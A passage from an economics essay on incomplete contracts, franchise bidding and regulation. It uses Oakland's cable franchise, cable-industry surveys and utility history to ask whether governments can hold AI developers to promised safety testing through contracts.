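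Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply the idea to public services, mainly prisons. Whether the government runs a prison itself or pays a contractor to do it, the operator can work to cut costs, which also lowers quality somewhat, and to improve quality. The government and the contractor can both see these changes, but neither could prove them to a court. The contract is also vague enough that neither kind of change breaches it, so a contractor can hire fewer or cheaper guards and still meet its terms.

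Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, measured in dollars. It saves c(e) and reduces quality by an amount worth b(e). Let i be the effort spent on improving quality, which produces a gain of β(i) after its running costs. The best outcome for everyone together satisfies two conditions:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The marks denote the gain from one more dollar of effort. In words, effort should continue until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, counting the damage to quality. A private contractor follows different conditions:

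c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The term b′(e) drops out because the contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without permission, so the damage falls on the government. The ½ appears because the contractor can't collect anything for an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, and the model assumes the two sides split the gain equally. If an improvement would cost the contractor $2 million in effort and be worth $3 million, the contractor's share would be $1.5 million, so it won't make the improvement.

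A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose effort e costs e, saves 4√e and lowers quality by e, all in millions of dollars. The best level of effort is 1, which saves 4 and lowers quality by 1, for a net gain of 2. The contractor raises effort to 4, where it saves 8, spends 4 and is 4 better off. The government loses quality worth 4, so the net gain is zero. A government employee would do too little, because they would need approval for each change and would have to share the net benefit. With an employee who is hard to replace, effort is about 0.44 and the net gain about 1.8. If cost cutting did only a tenth as much damage, the net gain would be 3.6 with the contractor and 2.8 with the employee.

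Hart and colleagues prove that the private contractor always has lower costs in their model, while its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting out is most dangerous when cutting costs does a lot of damage that the contract can't forbid and innovation would bring little benefit. AI safety meets the first condition better than the second, because a developer can save money by testing less, but better safeguards depend heavily on new ideas.

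Governments generally can't build frontier models in-house, so control rights are a more useful concept here than the choice between owner and contractor. A developer that owns its model decides when to update it, how to filter its answers and which staff to assign to safety. Under the GSA clause, it must report a change that materially weakens the guardrails, but it doesn't need permission to make one.

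Hart and colleagues also write that the problem goes away when customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among several suppliers. A company that cuts quality then gets a lower price, so competition protects quality in place of the contract. They think these conditions hold for most products but probably not for health care. AI safety looks more like health care. They add that any regulatory policy can also be seen as an incomplete contract. A regulator faces the same limits as a contracting agency on what it can prove. Its advantage, if it has one, is that it can make new decisions after the contract is signed without paying for the developer's consent.

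### When breaking a promise pays

Some safety promises are specific enough that dropping them is a clear breach. Penalties can help enforce these promises, and one can calculate how big they need to be. Suppose two firms compete for a contract. Each has a base cost of $10 million and promises safety work that costs another $4 million, such as a team that tests the model against new attacks all year. An honest firm has to bid at least $14 million to cover its costs. A firm that intends to drop the safety work can bid $11 million, win, and make a $1 million profit if nobody finds out.

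After the award, dropping the work saves 4. If q is the chance that the firm gets caught and F is the penalty, the expected cost of dropping it is q times F. The firm gains by breaking its promise whenever:

4 > q × F

To prevent this, the penalty must exceed 4/q, where q is the chance of detection. It must exceed 40 if that chance is 10%, and 8 if it is 50%.

The winning price doesn't affect whether a firm gains by cheating. A firm that won at 14 would save just as much by dropping the work as one that won at 11, so paying more does not by itself make the firm do the work. But the same calculation affects who wins. A cheating firm can bid as low as 10 plus its expected penalty. With a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of detection, it can bid 12 and easily beat the honest firm. Additional bidders make this worse because they raise the odds that at least one is prepared to cheat. The contract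 then goes to the firm least worried about getting caught, rather than the one making the best offer.

The chance of detection is the chance that the agency notices a breach, can prove it, and is willing to act on it. If the agency notices half of all breaches and can prove a fifth of those, the chance is 10%. If it pursues only half of the cases it could prove, the chance drops to 5% and the penalty has to exceed 80.

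Penalties of that size are unrealistic. Even 40 is more than three times the winning bid of 11. A small firm would go bankrupt before paying it, and courts in the US and other common-law countries often refuse to enforce a damages clause that looks like a punishment. Williamson quotes the legal scholar Ian Macneil, who calls contract remedies "among the weakest of those the legal system can deliver". The GSA clause caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the order, which is 2.75 on an order worth 11. The firm saved 4, so this charge alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. The agency may have other remedies, and the False Claims Act can be much harsher on a firm that lied, though it also requires proof.

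Raising the chance of detection is far more practical. An increase from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty from 40 to 8, which is less than the value of the contract. Detection at that rate requires people who inspect the developer's work during the year, with enough access and technical skill to notice if a test did not happen.

### What could make the promise hold

Defenders of bidding have several replies to Williamson. Each relies on somebody observing what the developer does, but not always the same person.

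Reputation is the most common safeguard against broken promises, since a developer that breaks one may lose later customers. Williamson accepted that informal sanctions and the prospect of future business restrain people, but he didn't think they would remove the temptation. Reputation also depends on future customers learning about the failure, and a private company choosing a chatbot will rarely hear that the developer skipped some testing for a government agency. Federal agencies normally consider past performance, but this works only if the contracting officer on the earlier job noticed the failure and recorded it. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that the price must also leave an honest firm with enough profit for the loss of future business to hurt. In the example above, an honest firm that wins at 14 only covers its costs, so it loses nothing if the agency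 never hires it again. Very tough bidding can therefore destroy a firm's incentive to protect its reputation.

A performance bond is money that the developer or an insurer puts up in advance and forfeits if the developer fails. This solves the problem of a firm that can't pay, but the agency still has to detect the failure. The bond therefore has to be as large as the penalty would have been, which is 40 at a 10% chance of detection. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, an honest firm has to raise its bid from 14 to 16, and some smaller firms will not be able to get a bond. If the developer disputes a claim, the agency has to convince the insurer or a court. The developer also has to trust the agency not to seize the bond unfairly.

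Damages clauses set in advance what a contractor owes for a failure, so the parties don't have to argue about how much harm it caused. They suit failures that a court can easily verify, such as a late delivery, an outage or a missing report, but do little to enforce a promise to take reasonable care. They also need an agency that is prepared to collect, and Williamson thought that public bodies often lacked the resolve. He quoted a writer on city franchises who observed in 1907 that a franchise agreement "is not self-enforcing" and that administrators may ignore the parts they are supposed to enforce.

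With repeated bidding, an agency can replace a developer without proving a breach in court. It needs to observe performance well enough to prefer another bidder, although a US agency can judge bids only on the factors it has announced. Rivals also need to know enough about the work to price it, and the current developer knows much more. Short contracts suit AI better than cable because models change so quickly. How much they help depends on what it costs the agency to switch, which the agency can reduce by keeping its data and software usable with more than one model.

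Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, give the most careful defense. They consider a service whose quality is observable to customers, rivals and the regulator but not verifiable. In every period a rival may offer a lump sum for the license, and the current holder may make a counteroffer. The higher offer wins. The regulator chooses only if the offers are equal, and it favors the holder if quality was high and the rival if quality was low.

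This is enough to discipline the holder, because the license is worth the same to both firms. If the holder provides poor service, a rival offers the full value of the license. The holder can't profitably offer more, and it loses the tie. If the holder provides good service, it would win the tie, so a rival doesn't spend money on preparing an offer. As long as its service stays good, the holder keeps the license indefinitely.

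The threat works only if the license is worth keeping. Let h be the profit per period from good service, l the larger profit from poor service, and r the interest rate per period. Good service pays if:

h/r > l/(1 + r)

The left side is the value of earning h in every future period, and the right side is the value of earning l once and then losing the license. In the safety example, dropping the work adds 4 to profit, so the condition becomes h > 4r. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an annual profit of a little over 0.4 is enough. The agency would pay about 14.4 a year instead of 14 and would not need a penalty of 40. If rivals can make offers only every five years, the interest rate over one period is about 61%, and the profit needed to offset the same saving of 4 per period rises to about 2.4.

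Neeman and Orosel also disagree with Demsetz and Posner about what firms should bid. When quality isn't verifiable, they argue, competition on the terms of service may select firms that promise excellent service and then provide very poor service. They would have the regulator set the terms and firms bid on how much to pay for the license. Their argument is a problem for proposals to award contracts to developers that promise more safety.

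The scheme requires the regulator to observe quality in every period, and rivals must observe it too, or they won't know when to challenge. Neeman and Orosel show that a noisy signal of quality can be enough if it isn't too noisy, but the holder then needs a higher profit. They assume many potential rivals with identical technology, which doesn't describe frontier AI. Poor service can also be a stable outcome. If rivals come to treat the original holder as untouchable, it can provide poor service forever without a challenge. Neeman and Orosel rule this out by assuming that rivals judge each holder only on its performance and don't remember the distant past. That assumption may not hold for a handful of AI developers, some of which are each other's suppliers or investors.

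The more basic difficulty for AI is that often no one can see poor safety. Cable customers notice bad service the same evening, but a model with weak safeguards can look fine until someone exploits it, and by then the developer may have won the next contract.

### Five predictions

Williamson and Goldberg described what can happen, but evidence is needed to show how often it does. Their argument leads to five predictions that can be tested against records of real contracts.

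If the theory is right, simple award criteria will be a poor guide to what the buyer gets. A bidder might win, for example, on the price of a service that few people end up using, or on a test that has little to do with the harm the buyer is worried about.

Winning bidders seek new terms after signing. Some companies may make buy-in bids, meaning they bid low and expect to negotiate better terms later. But some renegotiation is harmless, since an incomplete contract has to change when conditions do, so the number of changes is weak evidence of buy-in bids. Changes that come soon after signing and mostly favor the winner would be better evidence. Frequent changes that favor both sides would be evidence against buy-in bidding.

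When a winner falls short, agencies waive penalties, reduce them or extend deadlines instead of enforcing the contract. A record without penalties therefore doesn't show whether the winner kept its promises or the agency chose not to punish it. The useful evidence on enforcement comes from cases in which the agency knew about a failure and had the right to penalize it.

High renewal rates for incumbents would fit Williamson's account, but they would also fit successful contestable licensing, where a good supplier never faces a challenge. Telling the two apart requires evidence on quality or on whether anyone seriously competed at renewal.

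A public body that starts with a simple contract will add inspectors, audits, test requirements and dispute procedures until administering the contract resembles regulation. The strongest evidence against this prediction would be a complicated service that stayed good for years under a contract that hardly anyone supervised.

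## Case study: Oakland's cable television franchise

In 1970 Oakland, California, awarded a 15-year cable television franchise to the company that promised the lowest monthly fee. Four years later the city agreed to a smaller system, a later completion date and a much lower penalty than the rules provided for. Williamson used the case as the main evidence in his 1976 article and told it again in his 1985 book.

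Oakland was a reasonable test of competitive bidding. The city invited five applicants to price the same service, whereas New York City had awarded 20-year cable contracts in Manhattan without competition. Williamson judged that Oakland's political process was neither corrupt nor out of control.

### The competition

The city council set the franchise's terms in June 1969. The city could end the franchise for non-compliance after 30 days' notice and a public hearing, inspect the operator's records, and buy the system at replacement cost. The operator had to post a $100,000 bond and would automatically owe $750 for each day construction ran past three years.

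City staff then spent ten months asking likely bidders and community groups what the system should offer, so that all the companies would price the same thing. The invitation of April 1970 split the system into two tiers. The basic tier was FM radio and 12 television channels, nine of them local broadcast stations. The extended tier would carry "special programming", which the city left almost undefined. Applicants bid only on the monthly fee for the basic tier. The winner would later propose a price for the extended tier for the council to approve. The winner could also ask for higher rates once a year, but the invitation gave no price index or other test for judging such a request.

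The construction terms were more exact. The winner had to lay two 32-channel cables and cover the whole city within three years.

Focus Cable of Oakland bid $1.70 a month. The next lowest bid was $3.48, from Cablecom-General of Northern California, and TelePrompTer, the country's largest cable operator, bid $5.95. When Focus submitted its bid, it told the city that its backer, TeleCommunications, Inc. of Denver, had withdrawn. Without a backer, Focus was unlikely to have the money or the skill to build the system. But officials were reluctant to reject Focus because it was the only local bidder, it represented an ethnic minority, and its price was about half the next lowest.

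TelePrompTer solved the problem two weeks later by offering to finance the whole project as a joint venture with Focus. It would take a majority of the shares immediately and could raise its stake to 80% after a year. That stake required only 800 shares at $10 each, so control of the franchise cost TelePrompTer $8,000, apart from the money to build the system. Focus also agreed to buy TelePrompTer's equipment over other suppliers' when the quality was comparable. The council awarded the franchise in November 1970. TelePrompTer, which had wanted to charge $5.95 a month for basic service, would now provide it for $1.70.

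TelePrompTer never explained why it accepted that price. Williamson presumed that it expected to make its money on the extended tier. Less than three months after accepting the franchise, Focus asked to charge $4.45 a month for that tier on top of the basic fee, and the council agreed the next day. By November 1974 the system had 11,131 subscribers, of whom 10,361 took both tiers and paid $6.15 a month. Only 770 paid the winning bid of $1.70. The average subscriber paid about $5.84 for a first connection, more than three times that amount.

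This fits the prediction that a simple award criterion is a poor guide to what the buyer gets. The basic tier mostly gave people a clearer picture of stations they could already receive, and 93% of subscribers wanted more. Staff had considered this and believed a low basic fee would help poorer families and encourage the operator to develop the extended tier. But most of the applicants had run cable systems elsewhere and probably knew what subscribers would choose. Williamson did not rule out that they had deliberately misled gullible staff. An agency buying AI could make the same mistake by comparing developers' safeguards on a basic chatbot when its employees will mostly use a different version, perhaps one that can act on their files. The safeguards on that version would be left to a later negotiation.

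### The renegotiation

Construction was due to finish in December 1973, but by the following spring Focus had built 437 miles of the network, or 55%. Fewer households had subscribed than it expected. Focus had originally estimated that the whole system would cost $11.8 million. It now said it had already spent $12.6 million and would need $21.4 million in total, while city staff put the total at $18.7 million.

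Focus asked for two more years, and for permission to reach only 90% of households by then. It also asked to delay using the second cable until there was enough demand, which would cut the extended service from 38 channels to 30 and reduce the channels reserved for the city and its schools. Finally, it asked the city to waive the damages for delay and let it charge more for additional television sets. These requests fit the prediction that winning bidders seek new terms after signing.

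Staff considered four responses. The city could hold Focus to the contract, but they thought this would take great effort with "a recalcitrant operator" and might end in a lawsuit. The city could invite other companies to take over, but staff expected them to offer little more than the federal minimum, which included 28 channels, some two-way capacity and "significant" local programming. Staff considered this much less than Focus was still proposing. They rejected public ownership on philosophical and financial grounds, which left a compromise with Focus.

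Under the terms the council approved in 1974, Focus could build a single-cable system on a later schedule. The monthly charge for an additional basic connection rose from $0.34 to $1.70, the same as for the first. The basic fee and the $6.15 combined fee did not change. In return, the city raised its minimum annual payment from the franchise by $25,000.

The largest concession was on damages. The city charged $250 a day instead of $750, and stopped counting days when the council took up the amended franchise instead of when Focus finished the system. TelePrompTer paid $36,000. Williamson calculated that the original terms would have cost at least 20 times as much. City staff, who had been dealing with the company, had recommended that the council collect $240,000 for lost revenue.

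Oakland's breach was easy to detect and prove because anyone could check whether the cable was in place. The fine was supposed to be automatic, but the city chose not to collect most of it, as Williamson's theory predicts. An agency that suspected an AI developer of skipping safety tests would first have to find out whether the developer had run them, and would then face the same temptation to compromise.

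Leniency may still have been sensible, because the full fine might have bankrupted Focus and left Oakland with half a cable network and no operator. But bidders for a franchise can foresee that a city will probably not impose a penalty that would destroy its only supplier, so such a penalty does little to keep bids honest.

### Why the city did not take over

The ordinance allowed Oakland to terminate the franchise and to buy the system, but the city did neither. Williamson thought that the prospect of lawsuits and interrupted service gave the operator a strong bargaining position. The two sides would also have had to agree on the value of a half-built network, and the city had no quick way to settle that. It had the right to buy the system at the cost of reproducing it, but this formula was expensive when prices were rising.

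The city also lacked the people to run a cable system, so it would have needed to keep the operator's employees, who might not have wanted to work for the city. Bringing in another company would have avoided this, but staff did not ask other operators for bids. Williamson suggested that they may have feared the embarrassment of a second bad choice. He added that officials gain nothing personally from replacing a poor operator. Staff's own explanation was that rivals would have offered less than Focus, which is plausible, but they never tested it.

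These events are the closest the case comes to testing the prediction about renewal. The franchise still had about a decade to run when Williamson wrote, so the case is evidence of how hard it was to displace an operator partway through a contract, but not of whether rivals would have competed when it expired.

### More supervision than the city had planned

The ordinance required the system to meet the "highest and best accepted standards" of the industry, which turned out to be too vague to enforce. Subscribers complained about the quality of the service, and city staff could not judge for themselves whether the complaints were justified. In late 1974 the staff recommended hiring a consulting firm, Cable Dynamics, to design and carry out technical tests until June 1976. Focus agreed to pay the cost of about $10,750.

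The 1974 settlement required Focus to provide the extra channel capacity within a year of it becoming clear that the investment would earn 10% a year over ten years. To apply this test, someone had to forecast the revenue from a service that did not exist yet, decide which costs to count and compare the return with the target, as utility regulators do when they set prices. City staff had no auditors to check the figures. Williamson concluded that the city could either accept a monopoly or take on a regulator's role.

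### Opportunism, miscalculation and changed conditions

Williamson suspected that the $1.70 offer was a buy-in bid, but he called this uncertain. He pointed to the gap between the bids and to Focus's reorganization and search for a new partner, which looked like an attempt to get a foot in the door. He also noted that Focus's local status had helped it politically, and that the city later granted most of what it asked for.

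Focus's request for relief is weak evidence of opportunism, because an honest company in financial trouble would have asked for much the same relief, and a city with a half-built network would have had the same reasons to grant it. The gap between the bids is better evidence, but it may only show that Focus understood the rules. The city had invited companies to bid low on one tier and name a price for the other once they had no rival, so bidding this way was opportunistic in a sense but broke no promise.

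Other events look more like bad luck or bad judgment. Staff blamed the higher building costs on possible mismanagement, on inflation made worse by the delays, and on Focus underestimating both the miles of cable and the cost per mile. Inflation was outside the company's control. The low estimate may have been an honest mistake. Choosing the lowest bid makes such mistakes more likely, because the company that most underestimates its costs can often offer the best price. The shortage of subscribers was probably also a miscalculation, since cable was a young industry and nobody knew how many households would pay for it.

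The equipment is harder to classify. Focus was buying it from its majority owner, and a higher apparent network cost strengthened its case for better terms. Staff suspected these incentives had inflated the company's cost estimate, which was $2.7 million higher than theirs, but admitted they had no definitive proof. If they were right, this was the most serious opportunism in the case, and it would never have come before a court.

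Whether Focus had misled Oakland or made an honest mistake, in 1974 the city faced an operator that said it could not afford to keep its promises and a network that no one else was ready to finish. An AI developer that sincerely underestimates the cost of its safeguards could put an agency in the same position.

### What one city can show

Oakland shows that the problems Williamson and Goldberg predicted can occur together in an ordinary city after a real competition, but not how often they occur. Williamson acknowledged that the case was not representative and that Oakland had more trouble than usual. He defended studying it because extreme cases can reveal how a system works, and because one case contains many observations that can be checked against each other. That is a fair reason to use Oakland to study how bidding can fail. But a troubled case is likely to fit a theory that predicts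 trouble, and the study has no comparison city where a commission regulated the same service. Crocker and Masten stress that the useful question is how bidding performs relative to regulation. Inflation would have raised a regulated company's costs too, and a regulator might also have given it more time.

### Whether a better contract would have worked

Several of Oakland's mistakes look easy to correct. The city could have asked for prices on both tiers, tied later increases to an index, and required proof of financing before it opened the bids. The bond, which covered only 133 days of fines, could have been larger. Williamson thought it unwise to let an operator join with its equipment supplier. The Cable Television Information Center, an advisory body he cites, suggested that cities might forbid transfers of a franchise before construction, which could have kept TelePrompTer out.

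Los Angeles had a more careful procedure for buying out a utility at the end of its franchise. Three arbitrators would set the price within three months, using actual cost less depreciation and allowing nothing for goodwill. The London Underground power contract avoided Oakland's problems, which also suggests that a well-prepared buyer can do better. But according to *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, the contract took considerable resources to write and monitor, and the parties expected to modify it repeatedly.

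The first objection to this view is that Oakland could already fine and inspect the company, terminate the franchise and buy the system, but made little use of these powers. Stricter clauses would not have made officials more willing to act, and larger fines would have made the company's threat of bankruptcy more credible. Asking bidders to price the extended tier in 1970 would have meant describing a service whose technology and demand were still unclear, and a company planning to renegotiate could have bid low on both tiers. Each of the other proposed fixes needs someone to carry it out, such as an auditor for the equipment prices or arbitrators for the buyout.

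A better contract would probably have fixed the price competition, since the city's basic error was to compare bids on the wrong service. It would have helped less with the late construction, which came from costs and demand that no clause could control. Judging from London, a contract might have handled such problems well if a capable, well-funded buyer had monitored it for its whole term.

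## Surveys of cable franchises across many towns

Around 1990 two economists, Robin Prager and Mark Zupan, collected evidence from many towns, which could show whether Oakland's troubles were typical. Both concluded that the problems Williamson and Goldberg had predicted were less common or less serious than the theory suggested.

### Prager's two studies

Prager started by looking at cable franchises in 92 Massachusetts communities from 1973 to 1981. According to Crocker and Masten's review of the study, she examined how many companies bid, how the towns chose among them and how the winners performed. She considered competition adequate for most franchises. Construction schedules, service and price increases were generally reasonable, and she judged the overall experience "quite favorable."

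The Massachusetts towns also avoided Oakland's basic mistake of choosing on a single price. They weighed several criteria, and Prager thought the task was manageable for them. This is mildly encouraging for an agency that wants to rate safety alongside price, although channel line-ups and construction plans are easier to compare than safeguards.

Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, extended the work to 221 communities across the continental United States. She asked local officials whether the cable operator had built on time, how good its service was, how well it responded to them, and whether they had ever had a serious dispute with it. More than 20% reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays and fair-to-poor quality, but most seemed pleased with the service. Prager concluded that competition for franchises led to some opportunism, but that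 it was "not severe."

She then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to see which towns were more satisfied. Officials were happier with companies that ran more than 20 cable systems, which fits the idea that a company with many franchises protects its reputation.

Her other results are awkward for supporters of both bidding and regulation. Officials were more satisfied where the town had awarded the franchise without competition. But on five of her eight measures, they were less satisfied where the state or the town regulated cable rates.

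### Zupan on prices and extras

Zupan (1989), in *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television*, used survey data from 66 cable systems. Rates were lower where competition for the franchise had been stronger, which is the most direct support for Demsetz in any of these studies. Both basic and premium rates were higher where the town had obtained extras from the operator, such as free connections for public buildings, community programming and royalties, so subscribers paid for these extras.

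When Time Warner renewed its two Manhattan franchises in 1990, it made concessions worth over $20 million, including $8 million for a public studio and $3 million for a television studio for the city, according to City Journal's *The Case for Cable Competition*. Bidders will evidently offer more than a low price if officials ask, and they will charge for it. An agency that asks for safeguards should expect the same, and they may be worth paying for. But safeguards may be harder to check than a studio, which city officials can visit.

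Zupan also found that operators seldom broke their promises. When they asked to renegotiate, the main reason was usually an unforeseen event. This is evidence against widespread buy-in bidding, although Oakland showed how hard it can be to tell whether an operator was unlucky or had planned to renegotiate all along.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Competition, Rate Deregulation and the Commission's Policies* (1990), a comment by the agency's staff, quotes Zupan as crediting the good results to competition before the award together with the "informal and formal rate control mechanisms" that most towns had. His 66 systems are therefore evidence about bidding combined with some supervision after the award, not about bidding alone.

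### Seven changes of operator

Williamson predicted that the company holding a franchise would have a large advantage when the contract expired. Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, tested this by comparing 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones that other towns awarded at about the same time. If existing operators were exploiting this advantage, the renewed contracts should have been worse for the towns than the new ones.

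Zupan compared six terms and found significant differences in only two, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service. Basic prices were no more favorable to operators in the renewals. He thought that reputation, penalty clauses, the towns' bargaining power and the possibility that a town would take over the system had restrained the companies.

The same research reports that only seven of 3,516 cable communities nationwide, or about one in 500, had not renewed with the existing operator. Crocker and Masten take this to suggest that rivals could not compete on equal terms. Neeman and Orosel cite it to illustrate how hard it is for regulators to take a franchise away from a poor performer. But non-renewals would also be very rare if most operators were doing a good job.

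Prager's survey makes the last explanation harder to accept in full. If a fifth of the 3,516 communities had problems like those reported by the officials she surveyed, about 700 towns had them, and at most seven of those changed operator. The two samples differ, and a town has no reason to dismiss a company for late construction once the work is finished. Still, the gap suggests that towns rarely replaced bad operators.

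Zupan's comparison of contracts is better evidence than the renewal count, but it covers only what operators promised, and an operator could sign good terms at renewal and then perform badly. Renewing towns had also had cable for longer than towns awarding a first franchise, so the two groups may have differed in size or in the cost of serving them.

### No regulated towns for comparison

Crocker and Masten consider these studies careful but aimed at the wrong question. Prager and Zupan judged franchise bidding by itself, but a government has to choose between bidding and some other arrangement for the same service. A 20% problem rate would make bidding look like a success if 40% of towns with commission-regulated cable had reported similar problems, and like a failure if only 5% had. Nobody had the figure for regulated towns, because nearly all American towns supplied cable in much the same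 way.

The other difficulty is that the towns chose their own methods. Prager's regression treats the decision to hold a competition, or to regulate rates, as unrelated to how well the town expected things to go. But a town that knows a good company serves its neighbor may sign with that company without a competition, and its officials will later report that they are satisfied. Another town may start regulating rates because its operator is behaving badly. The regression would then make competition and regulation look harmful even if neither did any harm.

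This weakens both of Prager's awkward findings. It also limits how far the favorable ones apply to other services, since cable may have relied on franchise bidding because the method suited it. A service whose quality is harder to specify might have done much worse under bidding.

The survey may also understate the problems, because the officials who judged the operator worked for the government that had chosen it, and Williamson had warned that public decision-makers tend to defend their choices. However, officials who had spent years arguing with an operator might have exaggerated the problems instead.

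### Hazlett's argument for open entry

In *Cable TV Franchises as Barriers to Video Competition*, the economist Thomas Hazlett (2007) compares franchising with a different alternative, letting any company build a network in a town. He argues that exclusive franchising failed because local officials were trading a monopoly for favors. Hazlett discloses that AT&T, which wanted to enter the cable business, funded the study. He had also worked as an expert witness in lawsuits over cable franchises.

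Hazlett first argues that cable was never much of a natural monopoly. In an earlier working paper, *"Natural Monopoly" as a Justification for Legal Monopoly in CATV*, he used cost projections that the accounting firm Touche Ross had prepared for Sacramento, which was defending its exclusive franchise in court. One company would have cost about $59.8 million a year to run. Two competing companies would have cost $37 million each, or about 24% more in total, while serving somewhat more customers. Hazlett calculated that fixed costs were only about 12% of the total, because payments to programmers and many other expenses rise with the number of subscribers.

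Later evidence suggests that the benefits of competition can outweigh the duplicated cost. Crawford (2014), in *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era*, reviews studies of the few towns with two wired cable companies and reports that having a second company lowered prices by 8% to 34%.

If competition was possible, officials needed some other reason to forbid it. An article from the Cato Institute describes the bidding as an exchange in which companies offered shares in the business and subsidies for public-access television, and the city promised to keep competitors out. Companies would offer more for a stronger promise. One bidder in Sacramento promised to plant 20,000 trees. Companies elsewhere gave prominent residents up to 20% of the local subsidiary's shares for little or no money, in return for help winning over the council. As a measure of what the trade cost, Hazlett cites Zupan's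 estimate that the extras in franchise agreements accounted for about 11% of operating costs and 26% of capital costs.

Some of the exchanges were crimes. Irving Kahn, whose company TelePrompTer took control of Oakland's franchise, went to federal prison for bribing officials to get a franchise in Johnstown, Pennsylvania. In 1987 a federal jury found that Sacramento's city and county had used the claim that cable was a natural monopoly as a pretext to get larger campaign contributions for local officials.

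Hazlett chose these cases to support his argument, so they show that corruption happened but not how common it was. Minneapolis is more informative because its process was relatively clean, with citizen advisers, consultants and a state commission. Hazlett quotes a study of that competition, which found that council members treated every proposal they judged adequate as equal, then chose the winner on political grounds. Safety could likewise stop affecting who wins an AI contract if officials rated every developer's safeguards as acceptable.

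In Zupan's sample, more competition lowered rates, which would be surprising if favors had decided every award. Hazlett's account therefore does not explain everything in the surveys. But Hazlett and Zupan agree that subscribers paid for what officials obtained.

### What happened when the law changed

Changes in federal and state law come closer to a fair test than the surveys do, because individual towns did not choose them. Local authorities could regulate cable rates until the end of 1986, when the Cable Act of 1984 freed most systems from price regulation. The Act also ended towns' right to enforce the price terms in their franchise agreements (Jaffe and Kanter 1990, *Market Power of Local Cable Television Franchises*), so a company that had won a franchise by promising a low price no longer had to charge it.

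The act also made it harder to replace an operator. The Federal Trade Commission's staff pointed out that a town could not refuse renewal because of the company's prices or the mix, quality or level of its services, which were what subscribers cared about most. Towns could still hold competitions, but they had lost most of their means of enforcing the prices that resulted.

According to Crawford, cable prices rose by 56% between November 1986 and April 1991, or 24% after inflation. Part of the increase paid for better service. A government survey cited by the Federal Trade Commission's staff found that the average basic package grew from 26.6 channels to 32.1 in the first two years. But Prager, in a later study cited by Crocker and Masten, concluded from financial market data that deregulation had raised cable companies' profits. A Purdue University dissertation, *Essays in cable television*,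 found opportunistic pricing after deregulation, though less of it in several markets where other cable companies operated nearby. This evidence suggests that the low prices Zupan had observed depended partly on the towns' power to control them.

Congress restored regulation with the Cable Act of 1992, but that did not go well either. The Federal Communications Commission capped prices per channel in April 1993, and bills rose for nearly a third of subscribers, as many companies moved popular channels into new packages that the caps did not cover. The commission ordered a further 7% reduction in 1994 and began relaxing the rules later that year. Hazlett estimates that the average bill ended up about 9% below its previous trend, but fewer new customers signed up, which he takes as a sign that the loss of quality outweighed the lower price. Companies could save money on programming, repair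 technicians and customer service staff without breaking a price rule.

Crawford also finds the record of price regulation discouraging, for a similar reason. Regulators could not control quality, which companies could easily change. An AI regulator that set a limit on one test score could have the same problem. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended federal price controls on the most popular cable packages as of March 1999.

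Between 2005 and 2008, 19 states tried something closer to Hazlett's remedy by letting a company obtain a single statewide franchise instead of negotiating with each town. Bagchi and Sivadasan (2017), in *Barriers to Entry and Competitive Behavior*, used data on about 30,000 communities a year from 2004 to 2010 to compare price changes in these states with those elsewhere. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed prices nationwide.

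The reform reduced the price of basic service by 5.5% to 6.8% relative to the other states, and more new companies entered. Basic prices fell by a similar amount in communities that no new company had entered, which suggests that the threat of a rival was enough to lower them. Neeman and Orosel's licensing scheme relies on the same kind of threat. But the researchers found no significant effect on the average price of expanded basic service, which more people bought. Hazlett had estimated that nationwide competition between cable networks would be worth about $9 billion a year to consumers. The state reforms did not produce competition on that scale, so they are a limited test of his claim and give it modest support.

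### What subscribers could see

The favorable findings of Prager and Zupan concern failures that were hard to hide, such as late construction, higher bills and poor picture quality. Officials could therefore give reasonably informed answers to Prager's survey, and a town considering an operator could call other towns to ask about it.

An agency's staff will notice if an AI developer has an outage, misses a delivery date or raises its price, and the agency can tell other agencies. On these matters, the cable surveys give some reason to expect that a developer with many customers will mostly keep its promises, if the buyer retains some control after the award.

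An agency's employees, by contrast, would probably not notice a skipped safety test. A survey of 221 agencies could therefore find few complaints about developers' safety work whether or not the developers had done the testing. Comparing contract terms, as Zupan did, would not reveal the skipped tests either, because a contract would contain the same promise to test even if the developer broke it.

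Open entry would not solve this problem. New cable companies put pressure on old ones because households could compare prices and channels and switch. Customers who do not know that an AI developer skipped a safety test cannot switch because of it, and a rival that ran the test would have higher costs and no obvious advantage.

An agency could change this by having an outside tester run the test and report the result directly to the agency. The promise would then be more like a promise to lay cable by a set date, and the record of the cable franchises would be a better guide to whether developers would keep it.

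## Renegotiation and broken promises in other public contracts

The cable surveys did not allow a comparison between franchise bidding and regulation used instead, but evidence from other public services comes closer. American cities ran their gas, water and electricity by contract for decades before the states created regulators. Latin American governments awarded hundreds of infrastructure contracts at the end of the twentieth century, some with a regulator and some without.

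### From city franchises to state commissions

In *The Origins of Utility Regulation and the "Theories of Regulation" Debate*, Priest (1993) traced how US cities that had granted utility franchises increasingly left decisions to council subcommittees and arbitrators. According to Crocker and Masten, the cities knew they were dealing with monopolies, so they wrote price limits and quality requirements into the contracts. They still struggled to specify the service, adapt the contract when conditions changed, and check whether the company was complying.

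States then took over regulating electric utilities, starting in earnest in about 1907 and reaching almost every state by around 1920, according to *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, an article on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. This sequence fits the prediction that administering a contract for a complicated service comes to resemble regulation.

The change to state regulation does not prove that the commissions did a better job. Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, describes a group of economic historians who think state regulation was meant to create monopoly profits for the utilities. If they are right, the change reflects what the companies wanted, and customers may have been no better off. Commissions also ran into trouble in the same circumstances as contracts. Crocker and Masten cite Martin Zimmerman's study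 of abandoned electricity projects, which found that regulation was under the most strain when private parties would have been renegotiating or suing each other.

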